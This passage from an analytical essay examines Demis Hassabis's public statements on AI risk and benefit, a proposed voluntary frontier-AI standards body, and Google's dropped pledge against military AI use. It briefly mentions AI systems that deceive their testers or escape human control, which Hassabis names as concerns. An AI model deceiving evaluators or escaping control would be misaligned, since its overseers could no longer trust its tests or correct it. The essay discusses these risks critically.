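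Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end". The White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but 李 reports that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

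Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it would set rules for outside testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of that. Meta and many makers of open models were not expected to be in the first round. By early December 2026 the three companies had not announced a launch.

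This is much less than Hassabis asked for. FINRA can enforce its rules because American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A body that companies can leave at will has no comparable threat. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reported. A voluntary body could still be useful if it builds good tests that a government later makes compulsory, which is roughly the path in the July essay. But that depends on government action, and the White House had just stepped back.

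Hassabis still seems to want governments involved. On 1 December he backed a statement in which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human instruction. Hassabis called human oversight and regularly updated safety standards vital and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

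### What the plan leaves out

Even if the standards body worked perfectly, it would deal only with control, misuse and, in time, international rules, not with who gets the wealth, what happens to democracy or how people find purpose without jobs. Hassabis admits this, and ends his essay by asking what economic models and values a post-scarcity world would need. He says technologists should not settle these questions alone.

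Outside the plan, his company has done a little work on the economics. In January 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a "Chief AGI Economist" to study how economies might work after AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). In September Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. In one of the first, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for handling the economic disruption. In another, the philosopher Stephen Cave asks what kind of utopia people should want.

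Hassabis had complained that there was too little work of this sort, and funding some of it is better than complaining. But the institute describes its essays as conversation starters that do not represent Google's official view, so they don't commit the company to anything.

Google could go further without waiting for economists or governments. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company promises to give away a share of its profits if they ever become enormous. The promise costs almost nothing unless AGI makes the company extremely rich, which is the situation Hassabis says society has no institutions to handle. It would not solve the problem of distribution, because one company's donations can't replace a tax system, but it is one of the few steps a company can take alone.

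## Did his emphasis move from risk to benefit?

Hassabis's account of the dangers of AI changed little. Benefits took up more of his public message for a while around the spring of 2025, although reporters' questions and headlines explain part of that. The clearest change was that he let his company loosen its earlier limits on military uses of AI.

### The two *TIME* interviews

Billy Perrigo interviewed Hassabis for *TIME* in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again in April 2025. The first interview became the profile *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023).

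| | November 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Profile, with quotations in the order Perrigo chose | Edited questions and answers |
| Danger | AI is "on the cusp" of being able to make tools that could badly damage civilisation | "Still significant risk", but nobody can say how much |
| Where it comes from | Developers who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material" | "Bad actors" who repurpose AI, and systems that escape control |
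| Benefits | AGI will be "epoch-defining", like electricity, and should make the world more equal | Cures for perhaps all diseases, nearly free energy, travel to the stars |
| Military use | DeepMind has "red lines" against weapons and surveillance | Helping with cyber defence and biosecurity is "a moral duty" |

Part of the difference comes from Perrigo. He built the profile around a warning, whereas in 2025 he first asked Hassabis to describe the best case, a question almost anyone would answer with cures and clean energy. Perrigo also brought up radical abundance himself, by quoting Hassabis's words from 2022 back to him.

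In 2022, Hassabis argued that a world of radical abundance should have "less room for that inequality". He also said he liked the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen. So he was already promising abundance before 2025, and he was more specific then about sharing it.

His answer about the worst case is harder to attribute to the questions, because Perrigo asked about it directly. Hassabis said that science fiction had covered it a lot, then talked about misuse and loss of control. Perrigo told him that this was not a worst-case scenario and asked again. Hassabis then mentioned people using AI to find toxins, but he never mentioned human extinction, although he had signed a public statement about that risk less than two years before.

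He also said nothing about reckless rivals in 2025 until September. In 2022 DeepMind had no public chatbot, so he could criticise the rush from outside. By 2025 Google was selling Gemini, and the same complaint would have applied to his own company. In September he again warned against moving fast and breaking things, this time with social media as the example, according to Briefly's *The CEO of Google DeepMind warns AI companies*.

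### How dangerous he says AI is

Neither *TIME* piece contains a probability of disaster, so only Hassabis's wording can show whether he came to see less risk.

His wording was strongest in 2023, but it varied even then. On 2 May he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". According to Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, he called for "very careful controlled experiments" but also promised that DeepMind's work on AGI would not endanger civilisation any time soon.

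Four weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names him in its first sentence. The statement doesn't say how likely extinction is, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

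That October he told The Guardian that the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". He said countries had taken too long to act together on climate and must not repeat that delay with AI.

By August 2024, on DeepMind's own podcast, he was placing himself between people who saw no risk and people like Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who saw a lot. But he also said nobody yet knew how to contain an AGI. He most wanted to test models for deception, because if a model can deceive its testers, they can't trust their other tests either.

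In April 2025 he told Perrigo there was some evidence that controlling AI might be "a little bit easier" than the most pessimistic researchers had thought. At Davos in January 2026 he said technical safety was "very tractable". These remarks are the best evidence that he came to see less danger, but the change is small and he qualified both. He told Perrigo the risk was still significant, and he said at Davos that the problem was tractable only with enough time.

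A middle position may also be less comforting than it sounds. When Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that experts disagreed about the risk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, replied sharply. Soares said the disagreement was over whether the chance of total catastrophe was about 5% or at least 50%. If Soares is right about that range, a position halfway between the two would be alarming.

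### How much of his message is about benefits

Hassabis was promising great benefits long before 2025. At a conference in London in September 2018, he said he would be "very pessimistic about the world" if something like AI were not on its way, according to VSoft Systems' *Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis* (2018). He argued that people would not become less selfish and short-sighted any time soon, so technology had to improve instead. He made the same argument in very similar words to Perrigo more than six years later, when he compared AI to the cavalry. He also mentioned risk in 2018, saying that within five to ten years researchers might have to keep some work secret from "bad actors".

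In 2023, he warned about AI but also talked a good deal about its promise. In Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), he said developers had to be "bold and responsible" and called AlphaFold the "poster child" for AI in science. In Toronto that October, he compared the way companies were advancing AI to "the wild west" and called for an international body like the UN's climate panel. But he also talked at length about proteins, according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023). The event's hosts included the Gairdner Foundation, which gives prizes for medical research.

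In the August 2024 podcast, Hassabis again mixed risk and benefit, expressing worries about deception and containment while predicting that AI would cure all diseases, solve energy and climate, and bring radical abundance. Shortly after winning the Nobel Prize that October, he said AI might be overhyped in the near term but was "still massively underrated in the long term", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024).

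A month later, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) published *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, an article that leans heavily toward benefits. Three of its sixteen paragraphs discuss responsibility, near the end, after AlphaFold, fusion and flood forecasting. They mention "potential harms and misuse" but not extinction or loss of control, and they believe that "with enough time and care, human ingenuity will solve" the technical and ethical challenges.

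Hassabis made nearly the same claim about ingenuity in his July 2026 essay, but less reassuringly. He said it would work "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and complained that the field and society were not doing so. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since he wrote the earlier article to celebrate AI in science and the essay to propose a regulator.

The coverage was at its most hopeful in the spring of 2025. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to "radical abundance"* reproduces the opening of his *60 Minutes* interview that April. In June, Fortune led with his remark to *WIRED* about colonising the galaxy. Yet the transcript from WIRED (2025) shows that the video of that interview opens with Hassabis listing cures and new energy sources and then worrying about AI "built with the wrong value systems". Around that time, iTiger published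 a report headlined *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*. A reader's impression of Hassabis that summer would have depended heavily on which article they read.

His company was also publishing on the dangers. In April 2025, the month of the *60 Minutes* interview, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The 145-page paper discusses how to stop AGI from causing severe harm, up to the permanent destruction of humanity. Hassabis is not an author, so the paper is better evidence of what DeepMind took seriously than of what he chose to stress.

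Warnings took up more of his message in 2026, though he continued to talk about benefits. In February, Fortune reported, he was still promising radical abundance and a "new golden era of discovery" on a business podcast, a few weeks after saying at Davos that he wished for a slower pace. In May he told Axios that Anthropic's Mythos model, which had caught companies and governments unprepared, was "a good warning shot across the bow". He described the coming year of AI agents as "a practice run" and said that safety work had to speed up.

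### The end of the military promise

Hassabis's conduct changed more than his words. Google's promise against military use mattered to him when he sold DeepMind in 2014. He told TIME that he turned down a bigger offer from Facebook partly because Google was "very happy to accept" his ethical red lines. In 2018 he signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The same year, Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance.

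These promises had little to enforce them. DeepMind spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, so that no single company would control its AI, but Alphabet ended the talks in 2021. When Perrigo asked in 2022 whether the ethics board rumoured to be part of the 2014 sale existed, Hassabis said he couldn't answer because it was "all confidential".

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. That same month, in Paris, he told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe.

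Two months later, Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised to build AGI. Hassabis said he had not. He said the world had become more dangerous, and he no longer thought anyone could assume that democratic values would win. Open models had also given everyone access to fairly good AI, he said, so he wanted Google to concentrate on what it did best, such as cyber defence and biosecurity.

This is a reasonable case for some military work. Many people who oppose killer robots would be glad to have Google protect a power grid from hackers. But Hassabis was wrong to say that "Nothing's changed about our principles". His reason was that Google would still require the benefits to substantially outweigh the harms. The 2018 principles included a similar test, which Google kept, but they also listed uses that Google would not pursue, and Google dropped that list.

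In 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. That goes far beyond cyber defence and biosecurity, the uses covered by the case Hassabis made in 2025. Critics say the deal doesn't restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who co-wrote the 145-page paper, resigned over the deal. He had organised a petition against it that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. Turner says he also sent Hassabis a proposal for a review body, and that Hassabis told him to take it to two senior policy staff, who had not acted on it by the time Google signed.

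Hassabis may not have had the power to stop the deal. If Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, overruled him, the contract is better evidence of how little the 2014 promise protected DeepMind than of what Hassabis wanted. But nobody forced him to say the principles were the same.

His argument about open models also has a precedent from before ChatGPT. In early 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla research on how to get more capable models from the same computing power. DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether this would help less scrupulous companies, but DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know", Hassabis told TIME. This reasoning is sometimes sound, but it gets easier to use every year as more companies learn to build the same things.

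He was also more patient about releasing products in 2022, when DeepMind was holding back its chatbot, Sparrow, until it could cite its sources. By January 2026 he was proud of how quickly his teams released models.

### Which explanation fits best

Hassabis has largely kept the same message about both risk and benefit. He made the cavalry argument in 2018 and again in 2025, was talking about radical abundance by 2022, and repeated his line about being bold and responsible in 2023, 2024 and 2025. But this consistency doesn't explain why he stopped insisting on the military promise.

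The dates don't fit very well with the more cynical explanation that the Nobel Prize and commercial pressure made him more optimistic. Google put him in charge of its combined AI research unit in April 2023, to speed up its work, and he signed the extinction statement the following month. He was already promising an end to disease two months before he won the prize. Commercial pressure is a much better explanation for his conduct than for his optimism, since Google wanted government customers and faster releases.

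Hassabis's audience probably accounts for most of the variation in what he says. Within four weeks in May 2023, he reassured a business conference and signed a warning about extinction. Journalists add to this variation by choosing the questions, cutting the answers and picking the most striking line for the headline. The evidence is a selection of interviews, most of them edited, and a few pieces he wrote himself. Even a careful count of how often he raised each topic would partly measure what reporters asked him.

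Hassabis never stopped warning about AGI, though his warnings became more urgent in 2026. He gave one in the Paris interview, just before his most hopeful run of publicity, and during that run he told Perrigo that society wasn't ready. The July 2026 essay and his talk of the singularity that May were both more urgent than the 2024 article, probably because he thought there was less time left.

### Whether the new job frees him to say more

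Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, which may help a little. He no longer runs the business that builds and sells Gemini, and *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that he said stepping back from daily operations would let him focus on AGI's broader development. But he is still Alphabet's chief scientist, and investors watch what he does. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on news of the reshuffle.

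Others have gone further and left Google to get that freedom. Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, announced on the same day that he was leaving to co-found a research company. He said working outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Hinton left in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI.

Three weeks before he gave up his old job, Hassabis proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown, so the job did not stop him from making that proposal. Public criticism of Google itself would be better evidence of new freedom, and the Pentagon deal would be an obvious subject.
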